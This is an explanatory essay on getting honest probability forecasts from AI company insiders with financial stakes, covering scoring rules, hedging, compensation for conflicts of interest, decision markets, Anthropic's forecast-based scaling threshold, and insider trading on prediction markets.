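One way to deal with risk aversion is to offer a fixed prize and use the score to set the expert's chance of winning it. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, do this by comparing the expert's error with a random number and paying the prize if the error is smaller. With squared errors, an expert who reports probability r wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't.

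If the expert has no stake in the outcome, she ends up with her existing wealth, plus the prize if she wins it. However risk-averse she is, she wants the best chance of winning, and she gets it by reporting what she believes.

The shareholder's problem remains, because the prize itself is worth less to her when her shares do well. Her best report now satisfies

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × [utility the prize adds if the event happens / utility it adds if not].

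The engineer has logarithmic utility, believes the probability is 50%, and will have either $4 million or $1 million depending on the outcome. A $1,000 prize adds almost exactly four times as much utility if she ends up with $1 million, so she reports 20.01%, compared with 20% under the ordinary quadratic score. A $1 million prize would raise her report to only about 24%.

Paying the engineer in lottery tickets would work if her stake also took the form of lottery tickets. Her employer would have to replace her shares with chances of winning the same prize, which is hardly realistic. Some experimenters separate the forecast payment from the stake by drawing at random whether to pay participants for their forecasts or for the other task that gives them a stake. That can help in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls both payments, but the engineer will keep her shares whatever the result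 of the regulator's draw.

### Can anyone correct for a hidden stake?

Armantier and Treich cite a proof by the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that unbiased elicitation is impossible when the experimenter can't observe the expert's stakes. This holds even if the experimenter knows the expert's utility function and can run several experiments. Correcting the bias therefore requires finding out the expert's stakes or making some other assumption.

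Jaffray and Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (1999) develops two kinds of procedure for people whose other wealth is uncertain and hidden. One assumes that utility is bounded, which means there is a limit to how much better or worse off money can make someone. Gains and losses large enough to take the expert close to those limits would make the effect of her shares negligible. For someone with $44 million in stock, the regulator would have to risk enormous sums.

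Their other kind of procedure infers the expert's wealth in each case from choices she makes before anyone asks for her probabilities. This avoids the enormous sums, but it works only if she chooses consistently, she doesn't distort those early choices to influence what comes later, and her holdings stay the same in the meantime. Asking her to disclose her shares would be simpler, but the regulator would still have to estimate what they would be worth in each case and any effect on her job prospects.

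The event itself can also change how much someone values money, even if her wealth stays the same. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, designed an experiment for people with such preferences. An extreme case is an engineer who thinks money would be useless after the event. Her u′ is zero if the event happens, so the hedging equation gives a best report of 0% unless she is certain it will happen.

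The economist Robin Hanson proposed an insurance game that experts play before they obtain any relevant information. In equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, the experts will treat later payments in lottery tickets as if they were risk-neutral and the tickets were worth the same whether or not the event happened. They will also act as if they had all started from the same known probability. A scoring rule paid in tickets can then reveal that starting probability, updated with what each expert has learned since.

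The regulator would get the engineer's information this way, which might be all it needs. It would not necessarily get her personal belief, which may have started from a different probability. Timing is the harder requirement, because an engineer who has already seen the results of a training run can no longer play. Her company would have to hold the game before the run began, and the players would have to find the equilibrium.

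A more familiar correction is to test the expert on dice or other events with known probabilities, measure how far her reports stray from those probabilities, and then undo the same distortion in her real forecast. This can correct for ordinary risk aversion but not for the effect of her shares, because the roll of a die doesn't change what they are worth.

### How people respond in experiments

Armantier and Treich tested for hedging among 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. For each of 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, participants chose payments based on the quadratic score. In the basic version they could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. Some also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened, which gave them a stake in it. Others could place a bet on the event.

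The table gives the average report for an event with a true probability of 90%, calculated from the curves the researchers fitted to the simplest dice questions.

| What participants faced | Report for a 90% event |
|---|---|
| Flat fee, imaginary score | 88% |
| Score of up to 4,000 francs | 84% |
| Score of up to 40,000 francs | 67% |
| 4,000-franc score, 2,000-franc bonus if the event happened | 79% |
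| 4,000-franc score, 8,000-franc bonus if the event happened | 74% |
| 4,000-franc score, optional bet at double or nothing | 78% |
| 4,000-franc score, optional bet paying four times the amount staked | 73% |

The bonuses lowered the reported probabilities, but by less than the theory predicts. In theory, people with the smaller bonus should have overstated probabilities below 25% and understated those above it. They actually switched from overstating to understating at about 43%, compared with 48% for people with no bonus. People with the larger bonus should have understated every probability, but they still overstated those below 39%. The bonuses made no obvious difference for the least likely events. An engineer may also hedge less than the equation implies, so a regulator who applied the full correction could end up with too high an estimate.

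Larger payments for accuracy made the reports worse. The top payment of 40,000 francs was slightly more than the average monthly starting salary for a graduate. People offered it moved their answers much closer to 50%, which reduces the difference between what they earn if the event happens and what they earn if it doesn't. Participants with only imaginary scores gave less biased but noisier answers and made more mistakes in ranking the events.

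Hossain and Okui's binarized rule pays in lottery chances, which is meant to remove the pull towards 50%. They found that predictions were closer to the true probability under this rule than under the quadratic score. But *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) found that many people still misreport under the binarized rule, and do so more often when they can see how it pays.

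Danz and colleagues told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a random draw had picked a red urn, and then asked them for that chance. They told all the students that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning $8, but showed only some of them the exact chance of winning with each answer. Students who saw these chances gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the true chance of a red urn was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Only 15% of the students who saw their chances of winning got all of these questions right, compared with 50% of those who didn't.

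The payoffs suggest why. If the urn has an 80% chance of being red, someone who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning when it is red and a 36% chance when it is blue. Reporting 70% changes those chances to 91% and 51%. Giving up 5 points in one case to gain 15 in the other looks attractive, but it lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, which costs an average of 8 cents on an $8 prize.

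Other tests by the same researchers also suggest that the incentives caused the false reports. In a group that learned the payoffs only through feedback after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports but didn't eliminate them. When the researchers dropped the forecasting task and asked 162 people to choose between the pairs of lotteries, most didn't pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning. Measured risk aversion didn't predict who misreported.

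The quadratic score did no better on this test. When the chance was not 50%, people who saw the payoffs gave false reports 39.2% of the time, compared with 25.6% for those who didn't. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull towards 50% under the binarized rule, but it reanalysed the original data instead of running a new experiment, so it checks only the calculations.

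This pull can hide real disagreement. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which men were more confident than women of winning a contest. When participants didn't see the payoffs, men rated their chance of winning about 15 percentage points higher than women with similar scores did. When they saw the payoffs, the gap was about 4 points and could have been due to chance. A survey comparing AI company staff with outsiders could understate their disagreement in the same way if one group held more extreme views.

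One response is to tell experts that honesty pays best and leave out the table of payoffs. People given a short description of the payment procedure, without the numbers, made false reports only 24.5% of the time. But the assurance isn't true for a risk-averse shareholder. An AI engineer can probably work that out, and a regulator that gave her the assurance would be misleading her.

Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for less precise answers, such as whether the chance is above or below 30%, because the incentives for a coarse answer can be simpler and stronger. That might suit a regulator whose decision depends on a single threshold, although the engineer may then care which side of the threshold her answer falls on.

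It's also unclear how much payment improves answers. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which paid methods did better than unpaid questions. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which theoretically sound payment methods didn't always produce better data than simply asking. Nearly all this evidence comes from students or online participants answering artificial questions for small sums. It shows that a method proven to reward honesty in theory doesn't guarantee honest answers, but it is weak evidence of how senior engineers would behave.

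### When the expert doesn't have a single number

The dice experiment also included questions whose probabilities were harder to work out. With no bonus and the same 4,000-franc score, participants reported about 76% for a 90% event when they had to consider the sum of the two dice, compared with 84% for the simplest questions. Armantier and Treich think aversion to ambiguity could explain the difference. Questions about future AI systems are far more ambiguous, because nobody can calculate the right answer even in principle.

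The engineer may think the chance of automated AI research is between 30% and 50%, without favouring any number in that range. Ordinary scoring rules require her to pick one. If she could report the whole range, the regulator would learn how unsure she is but would need a way to score the range.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) explains why it is difficult to get an honest forecast from an expert who can only narrow a probability to a range, such as 30% to 50%. The report with the best expected score if the chance is 30% may not be the best if it is 50%, so she can't always rank the possible reports. Earlier researchers had proved that no fixed scoring rule can give her a strict incentive to report the range she actually believes when she has nothing else to guide her.

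Singh and colleagues propose that the decision-maker tell the expert how it might turn a range into a decision, such as by taking the average or preparing for the worst case. This gives the expert a way to compare reports. But if the decision-maker announced that it would always use the midpoint, ranges of 30% to 50% and 39% to 41% would lead to the same decision, and the expert would have no reason to reveal which was hers. The decision-maker therefore announces only the probabilities with which it will use each method, and randomises the score in the same way. Singh and colleagues prove that the expert then does best by reporting her true range.

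The proof assumes the expert cares only about her expected score. A risk-averse engineer with shares in her employer would still value the payment more if the event didn't happen, so she would have a reason to lower the whole range she reports.

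## What if the forecast will move a decision the expert cares about?

So far, the engineer hasn't cared what the regulator decides. If she does care, she may gain more by changing the decision than by being accurate.

Suppose the engineer's employer has released a new model, and independent testers will spend a year testing whether it can carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The regulator asks the engineer how likely the testers are to find that it can. If she reports 20% or more, the regulator will restrict the model until the tests finish. The restriction would cost her $200,000 in share value, which is less than 0.5% of the average Anthropic employee's holding. The tests will go ahead whatever the regulator does, so the question will resolve. She is also risk-neutral, so she has no reason to hedge.

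She believes there is a 30% chance that the testers will find the danger. Under the quadratic score, reporting just under 20% costs her an average of b × 0.1² = 0.01b more than reporting honestly, but it saves her $200,000. The score therefore deters the lie only if b is at least $20 million. At that level, an honest report of 30% would cost her $9.8 million if the testers found the danger, and the regulator would have to pay her a fee of about $4.2 million so that she breaks even on average.

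| Size of b | Beliefs at which she gains by reporting just under 20% |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20% to 100% |
| $1 million | 20% to about 65% |
| $20 million | 20% to 30% |
| $2 billion | 20% to 21% |

No finite b deters every expert from misreporting, because one who believes the probability is 20.1% can avoid the restriction by lowering her report by just over a tenth of a percentage point.

Keeping the threshold secret helps a little. If the engineer thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 30%, each percentage point she takes off her report saves her $10,000 on average. With b at $20 million, her best report is then 27.5%. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) points out that secrecy reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

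### Paying the expert for the decision

Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, a payment that offsets the expert's interest in the decision and leaves only the incentives of an ordinary proper scoring rule.

1. The regulator works out what each decision is worth to her. Leaving the model alone is worth $0, and restricting it is worth −$200,000.
2. It picks a proper scoring rule, such as the quadratic score with b at $1,000 and a fixed fee of $250.
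3. It subtracts the value to her of whichever decision it takes. Subtracting −$200,000 means adding $200,000, so she receives that sum if the regulator restricts the model and no extra payment if it doesn't.
4. Her total gain is the payment plus the value of the decision:

(score − value of the decision) + value of the decision = score.

The $200,000 payment offsets the $200,000 she loses from the restriction. If she believes the probability is 30%, reporting just under 20% now only lowers her expected score by about $10. Any positive b would make honesty her best choice. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert is a proper score minus the decision's value to her.

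The adjustment can also depend on the outcome. If the employer would have to withdraw a dangerous model anyway, the restriction might cost her only $50,000 when the testers find a danger, so the regulator would pay her $50,000 in that case. She doesn't need to know the threshold in advance, as long as she trusts the regulator to make the right adjustment for whatever it decides.

Her incentive to be honest depends only on the difference between the two payments. The regulator could instead charge her $200,000 if it leaves the model alone and pay her nothing extra if it restricts it, but she would refuse to take part unless somebody could compel her. For an expert who is free to refuse, Boutilier requires that honest participation be worth at least as much to her as her favourite decision. Here, the regulator must pay her the full $200,000 if it restricts the model, plus a fee that covers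 her expected loss on the score. With b at $1,000, the $250 fee is just enough.

### When the regulator knows her interest only roughly

Suppose the restriction would cost the engineer $120,000, but the regulator estimates the cost at $200,000 and pays her that amount. She then gains $80,000 if the regulator restricts the model. With b at $1 million, an expert who thinks there is no danger would give up only $40,000 by reporting 20%, so anyone who puts the risk below 20% would exaggerate it.

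Boutilier gives limits on how bad this can get. Say the regulator knows what each decision is worth to the expert to within a range of width δ. If it bases its compensation on any values within those ranges, she can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. If it uses the same point in every range, such as the midpoint, she can gain at most δ. Under the quadratic score, the gap between her report and her belief is then at most

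√(δ/b).

If δ is $10,000 and b is $1 million, her report can differ from her belief by at most 10 points. Raising b to $4 million lowers that limit to 5 points.

A misreport harms the regulator only if it changes the decision, and even then it does little harm if the two options are almost equally good. Suppose a restriction would cost the public $20 million and leaving a dangerous model unrestricted would cost $100 million, which gives the 20% threshold. If the true chance of danger is 21%, leaving the model unrestricted costs the public an average of $1 million more than restricting it. The difference is $10 million at 30% and $45 million at 65%. Boutilier therefore suggests designing the score so that misreporting is most expensive near the threshold, especially where the loss from a wrong decision rises steeply.

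These limits help little with large shareholders. To know the interest of someone with $44 million in shares to within $10,000, the regulator would have to predict the restriction's effect on the share price to within about 0.02% of that price. It would also have to estimate the dollar value of her loyalty to colleagues, her career prospects and any fear she has of the technology.

### Who would pay, and would anyone accept?

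Boutilier argues that a decision-maker can't always avoid the problem by ignoring experts who have a conflict of interest, because organisations often have to rely on them and may not know who they are. Compensation is most practical when the expert's interests are close to the decision-maker's, or when the expert's stake is small compared with the value of a good decision.

In the worked case, $200,000 is a reasonable amount to pay for one honest answer, because restricting the model when the risk is 30% saves the public $10 million on average. But if the restriction cut the share price by 5%, the average Anthropic employee would lose $2.2 million. Compensating a panel of 50 such employees would cost $110 million, more than the damage the regulator hoped to prevent.

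A large panel may not need full compensation. If the regulator uses the median report and the engineer has a 1% chance of tipping it, her lie is worth only $2,000 on average. A b of $200,000 would then be enough to deter her at a belief of 30%. This works less well if she and her colleagues agree to shade their answers.

Political objections may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. The regulator would be paying a company's staff when it restricted the company's product, which the company could call a bounty for raising alarms. Taxpayers might object to compensating wealthy shareholders. A levy on AI developers could fund the payments, but they would still have to go through someone other than the employer to keep an engineer's answer private. An engineer who feared the model and wanted it restricted would have to pay the regulator when it imposed the restriction. Boutilier develops the rule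 mathematically and doesn't test whether real experts would accept it or respond as predicted.

### Forecasts about options nobody chooses

In the examples so far, the tests go ahead whatever the regulator decides. Many decisions instead need a forecast for each option, such as the chance of a serious incident if a company releases a model now and the chance if it tests the model for three more months first. The company will take only one option, so nobody can check the forecast for the other.

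Robin Hanson proposed decision markets for such choices. The company opens one betting market for each option, picks the option with the best forecast, and cancels all bets on the others. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, discuss Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's example of how this can fail even if the traders don't care which option the company picks.

Suppose the market gives an 80% chance of a year without incidents if the company tests first, and 30% if it releases now. A trader agrees with the first figure but thinks the second should be 75%. If she corrects it to 75%, the company will test first and cancel the bets on releasing now, so she will earn nothing. If she raises it to 81%, the company will release now, which she considers the worse option. Under the quadratic score with b at $1,000, she then expects to earn about $199, because 81%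 is much closer to her belief than 30% was. A later trader with the same beliefs would earn nothing by changing the 81% to 75%, so the market can stay at the wrong figure.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the company picks an option by a fixed rule, no payment formula can make honesty about every option an expert's single best strategy. Chen and Kash showed that this becomes possible for a single expert if every option has some chance of being chosen. For example, the company could pick the seemingly worse option 1% of the time and multiply the expert's score by 100 when it does. The small chance and the large multiplier cancel out, so the expert has as much reason to be accurate about that option as if the company were certain to choose it.

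This is a lot to ask in AI safety, because a regulator would have to release a model it considered dangerous one time in a hundred, and people would doubt that it would do so. The payments would also be erratic. With b at $1,000, an expert who gave the rarely chosen option a 90% chance of success would owe $81,000 if the regulator chose it and it failed. Randomising doesn't fix every market either. In one of Chen and Kash's examples, a trader who agrees with market forecasts of 80% and 70% does best by changing both to 75%, so the decision-maker can't tell which option is better.

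Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* avoids randomising by making experts compete, so that one expert's gain is another's loss. An expert who steers the decision towards an option that is easy to predict then helps a rival just as much. But this removes only the incentive created by the accuracy payment. Two engineers with shares in the same company would still both lose money if the regulator restricted its model.

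### Giving the expert a share in the result

Paying for accuracy can also lead an expert to recommend a bad option because its outcome is easy to predict. Under the quadratic score, an option that is certain to fail costs her nothing if she forecasts the failure. With b at $1,000, an option with a 60% chance of success costs her $240 on average, even if she correctly forecasts 60%.

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that a decision-maker who always follows the expert's recommendation can get around this by giving or selling the expert shares in its own success. Suppose the company offers her up to 1,000 shares, each paying $1 if a year passes without a serious incident. The first share is almost free, and each later share costs a tenth of a cent more than the one before. If she thinks the best option has an 80% chance of success, she buys 800 shares, because the next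 would cost more than the 80 cents she expects it to pay. She spends $320 and expects to receive $640. If she recommended an option with a 75% chance, her expected profit would fall from $320 to about $281. She therefore recommends the better option, and the number of shares she buys shows how likely she thinks it is to succeed.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this is essentially the most a decision-maker can get without distorting the recommendation. The decision-maker can learn which option the expert thinks is best and how much value she expects from it on average. It can't also give her a strict incentive to reveal the chance of a particular outcome, such as a rare catastrophe, since she might then recommend an option because she could predict that outcome well. For the same reason, it can't let her bet on failure by short-selling the shares.

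AI companies already do something similar when they pay staff in stock. The engineer's shares give her a reason to advise her employer well, at least on decisions that affect the share price. The regulator needs her to care about the public instead. With the figures above, giving her 2% of the public's gains and losses would make her recommend a restriction whenever she put the danger at 30% or more, though she would still advise against one if she put it between 20% and 30%. She would also bear $2 million of the damage if she called the model safe and it wasn't, which is close to making her personally liable for her forecast.

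### Experts who can change the outcome

Some insiders can also make their forecasts come true. Suppose a manager at an AI company believes there is a 90% chance that the company will release its next model by June 30. If b is $1 million, an honest report costs her an average of $90,000. If she can delay the release until July, she can report 0% and lose nothing, so the accuracy payment gives her a reason to delay.

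Chen and Kash describe work by Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo on scoring rules that don't reward such interference. In this example, the regulator could add a bonus of $1 million if the release is on time. The manager would never gain by delaying it, whatever she had reported, but she would have a reason to rush the release even if the model needed more testing. The regulator therefore has to know which outcome it wants before it can design the payment, which is awkward for AI because a delay might mean either manipulation or proper caution.

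The same problem affects forecasts of test results. A team that has predicted a low score can spend less time getting the best performance out of its model. This is harder to spot than a late release, because outsiders rarely know how well the model could have done.

### Advice without payment

Most experts who advise governments aren't paid for accuracy. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. In the cyberattack case, a restriction would cost the engineer $200,000 no matter how dangerous the model is. Without a payment for accuracy, she would always report less than 20%, and a regulator that understood her interests would learn nothing from her answer.

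The engineer can tell the regulator more if their interests partly match. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that an expert with a known bias can then send believable messages, but only vague ones. Suppose the regulator can set the strictness of its rules anywhere from 0 to 100 and wants the strictness to equal the percentage risk. The engineer wants the rules to be 10 points less strict than that. If the regulator took her figures literally, she would subtract 10. If it added 10 to correct them, she would subtract 20, and so on.

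If every level of risk is equally likely beforehand, she can credibly say only whether the risk is above or below 70%. The regulator responds to "below" with a strictness of 35 and to "above" with 85, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the risk is exactly 70%, she wants a strictness of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. At any lower risk she prefers 35, and at any higher risk she prefers 85, so she has no reason to lie. But she can't credibly tell the regulator whether the risk is 5% or 65%.

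She can communicate more when the conflict is smaller. With a 5-point difference in preferences, she can credibly report one of up to three ranges, and with a 1-point difference, one of up to seven. At 25 points or more, she can't communicate anything. A regulator that asks an unpaid shareholder for an exact percentage may therefore get a number that is much less informative than its precision suggests.

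Consulting a second expert can help if she has the opposite bias. The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn. They found that hearing both was always better than hearing one if the experts wanted to push the decision in opposite directions, but that the second expert added nothing if both wanted to push it the same way. A regulator that consults ten shareholders of one company may therefore learn little more than it would from the least biased of them.

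In AI, it is hard to find an opponent who is equally well informed. Campaigners for tighter rules and rival companies usually haven't seen the company's internal results. The regulator might find a safety researcher inside the company who wants the restriction, or give an outside critic access to the same evidence.

### A threshold that depends on the company's own forecast

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a safety decision depend on an insider forecast. The company plans extra safety measures once AI has sped up its research enough. To meet that threshold, either Anthropic's models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automated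 research accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

Allowing forecasts can help a company introduce its safety measures earlier. If it waited for a new model's test scores to show that progress had doubled, it would act late, because the research behind the model would already be finished. But the wording doesn't say how confident the company must be to "expect" a doubling, or how soon the doubling must come. Two executives who both put the chance at 40% could honestly disagree about whether the company had met the threshold.

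On November 10, 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this wording with earlier versions. On November 2, the company had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The amended prospectus based the decision on expected progress from future models and the company's overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about that.

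The company had reasons to lean either way. Announcing that it had met the threshold could attract regulators and commit it to more safety work. But given the business plan Mowshowitz described, it was also good news for investors. According to Zinner, the filing omits which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and when, and METR's assessment had to leave out some of the company's forecasts.

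Meeting the threshold had fairly mild consequences, which may have made the result easier to announce. Anthropic's plans include ambitious security research, detailed logging of its AI development, and regular tests of whether its models behave as intended. In its policy, Anthropic describes its safety roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and says it can't commit on its own to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. If a regulator attached a mandatory pause to the same threshold, the company would have much more reason to forecast slightly less than a doubling.

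Checks on the company's judgement are also limited. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the greater transparency of an earlier version of the policy but noted that its roadmap and risk reports still relied largely on self-reporting. But the current version requires at least one disinterested outside party to review the risk reports that follow once the threshold is met. That reviewer would have more to check if Anthropic gave a probability that progress would double by a given date and fixed the baseline and measurement method in advance.

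## Do prediction markets bring out what insiders know?

The payment rules described so far depend on someone asking the engineer for a forecast, and her employer can tell her not to answer. No one has to ask her in a prediction market, which is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 20 cents, the price implies a 20% chance, and anyone with good reason to think the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying.

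### How a trade moves the price

On an ordinary exchange, every buyer needs a seller. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes a case where one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they are uninformed. Nobody wants to bet against her, so the price never reflects what she knows.

Hanson's solution is a market scoring rule. A sponsor, such as the regulator, posts a starting probability, and anyone can replace the current figure with her own. When the question resolves, she receives the score for her figure minus the score for the one she replaced. In the logarithmic version, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, recommends, the payments are

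b ln(new price / old price) if the event happens, and

b ln((1 − new price) / (1 − old price)) if it doesn't.

Suppose the regulator sponsors a market on whether AI will do most AI research within two years. It sets b at $10,000 and starts the price at 20%. The engineer believes the chance is 40% and raises the price to match.

1. If the event happens, she receives 10,000 × ln(0.40/0.20) = $6,931.
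2. If it doesn't, the formula gives 10,000 × ln(0.60/0.80) = −$2,877, so she pays $2,877.
3. Her expected profit is 0.4 × 6,931 − 0.6 × 2,877, or about $1,046.

Stopping at 30% would reduce her expected profit to $821, and going on to 50% would reduce it to $845, so she does best by moving the price to the probability she believes. On the screen, her trade would look like an ordinary purchase of 9,808 contracts for $2,877, or about 29 cents each.

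If a later trader lowers the price to 35%, the sponsor's gain or loss depends only on the overall move from 20% to 35%. The sponsor loses $5,596 if the event happens and gains $2,076 if it doesn't. However many people trade, the sponsor can't lose more than $16,094, which it would owe if the price reached 100% and the event happened.

The engineer's shares still distort her incentives, because this is a proper scoring rule like the others. In the earlier hedging example, she reported about 14% when she believed 40%, so here she would sell and push the price further from her belief. Pushing it back would take someone with similar knowledge and no shares.

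### Why silence raises the reward

When a company keeps a secret well, the market price is likely to be further from the truth, and an insider can make more by trading on what she knows. The sponsor doesn't need to find out who the experts are, since people who think they know better than the market price will choose to trade. Traders may not have to identify themselves. Polymarket, one of the largest exchanges, records trades on a public ledger under digital wallet addresses, which don't show the owners' names.

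But the engineer is unlikely to risk her job for an expected profit of $1,046. b would have to be about $420,000 for the same trade to earn her $44,000, which is 0.1% of the average Anthropic employee's holding. Small markets will mostly attract insiders who have less to lose or don't expect to get caught.

### What happened inside Google, Ford and Koch

Some companies have run prediction markets for their own staff. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied three of the largest, at Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries.

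| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005 to 2007 | 2010 | 2008 to 2013 |
| Traders | 1,465, open to all staff | 902, from relevant departments | 57, by invitation |
| Main subjects | Company goals, such as launch dates and user numbers | Weekly car sales and the appeal of new features | The economy, commodity prices and politics |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
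| Squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

The markets did better than the experts in every comparison, but some of the experts were weaker competition than others. Ford employed professional sales forecasters, and its market's advantage over them could plausibly be due to chance. At Google and Koch, the "experts" were mostly staff who had helped set the ranges that people bet on, and they may not have tried as hard.

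Google's markets were too optimistic, mainly about whether projects would finish on time. Contracts on an on-time finish that were priced at 50 cents were worth about 25 cents on average. Forecasts of product quality and user numbers showed no clear bias. Koch's markets, which dealt with events outside the company, showed almost no bias.

People working on a project, and their friends, made about 10% of the trades at Google. They tended to be optimistic and didn't profit from their inside position. Newly hired staff were also optimistic. Programmers and headquarters staff tended to bet against this optimistic bias and earned more, which made prices more accurate. The bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period, as traders learned from their mistakes and the less skilled ones dropped out.

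Optimism also rose with Google's share price. When the shares gained 2%, contracts on good outcomes for the company traded 3 to 4 percentage points higher than on an average day. The effect faded within two days, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute it to mood rather than real news about the company. This suggests that the forecasts of AI company staff could shift with the stock market, though it doesn't show that owning shares biased anyone.

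*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the same markets, found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades. A hundred employees may therefore provide far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

### AI insiders on public exchanges

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on Polymarket and other prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. OpenAI confirmed that its policies forbid such trading but didn't name the employee or describe the trades. This is the clearest known case at an AI developer, although the finding comes from the company's own investigation.

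Other evidence about OpenAI comes from trading patterns. According to the same report, the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 bets by 60 wallets as suspicious, going back to March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Another new wallet bet that Sam Altman would return as chief executive, two days after the board removed him. It made more than $16,000 and never traded again. In December 2025, The Information found four accounts that had made over $13,000 between them by betting that OpenAI would release a model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

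These patterns are suspicious, but they don't identify anyone. Some new accounts will win large bets by luck, and people also open accounts when a rumour spreads online. The 13 wallets would be stronger evidence if we knew how many new wallets had bet on the wrong outcome.

The largest case against a technology company employee involves Google search data, not AI. In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that he used confidential Google data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. He allegedly bet first that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the year's most-searched person, then placed new bets when internal data showed the singer D4vd in the lead (Fortune, 2026). If the allegations are true,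 his trades made a public price reflect Google's confidential data, much as the theory predicts.

Spagnuolo has asked the court to dismiss the case. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes his lawyers' argument that the bets were ordinary gambling and not swaps, a type of financial contract that US commodities law covers. The lawyers also argue that the United States has no authority over an Italian citizen who traded from Switzerland on a foreign exchange, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

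The case of Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier, may settle the question about swaps sooner. Prosecutors accuse him of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) puts his alleged profit at about $410,000 and calls his the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that, as of December 7, he was due to stand trial in New York and the swap question was still open.

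### Who now forbids it

Employers, exchanges and regulators all became stricter about insider trading on prediction markets during 2026. The Information reported that more companies were extending their bans on trading shares with confidential information to cover prediction markets. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) advised companies to check that their policies covered these markets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, sued Spagnuolo on the day prosecutors announced their charges. It is seeking fines, restitution and a trading ban, according to The Block's *US charges Google engineer with using internal search data*.

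The exchange Kalshi suspended a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast and reported him to regulators over about $4,000 of trades (GBH, 2026). Kalshi also said it would require traders in some sensitive markets to disclose their work background, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026). Polymarket referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department, according to the headline of Tupikova (2026).

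Engineers who follow the rules will now stay out of public prediction markets about their employers, so the insiders who still trade will tend to be people willing to break the rules. These traders have good reason to keep their bets small to avoid being noticed.

### Does insider trading make prices more informative?

Prediction markets exist to gather private information, so banning insiders may seem self-defeating. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and Kalshi courted insiders, arguing that their bets provided a "signal". *ForesightFlow* (2026) argues that easy access and pseudonymous accounts help these markets collect information, but also make it unusually easy to trade on secrets.

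The main economic objection is that insiders' profits come from other traders, who may leave. Suppose a contract is equally likely to pay $1 or nothing, and a dealer will sell one contract to any customer or buy one from them. A quarter of his customers are insiders who know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. The contract then has a 62.5% chance of paying if a customer buys and a 37.5% chance if a customer sells. To break even, the dealer must sell at 62.5 cents and buy at 37.5 cents, so customers without inside information lose an average of 12.5 cents per contract. If only 2% of customers were insiders, the others would lose an average of 1 cent.

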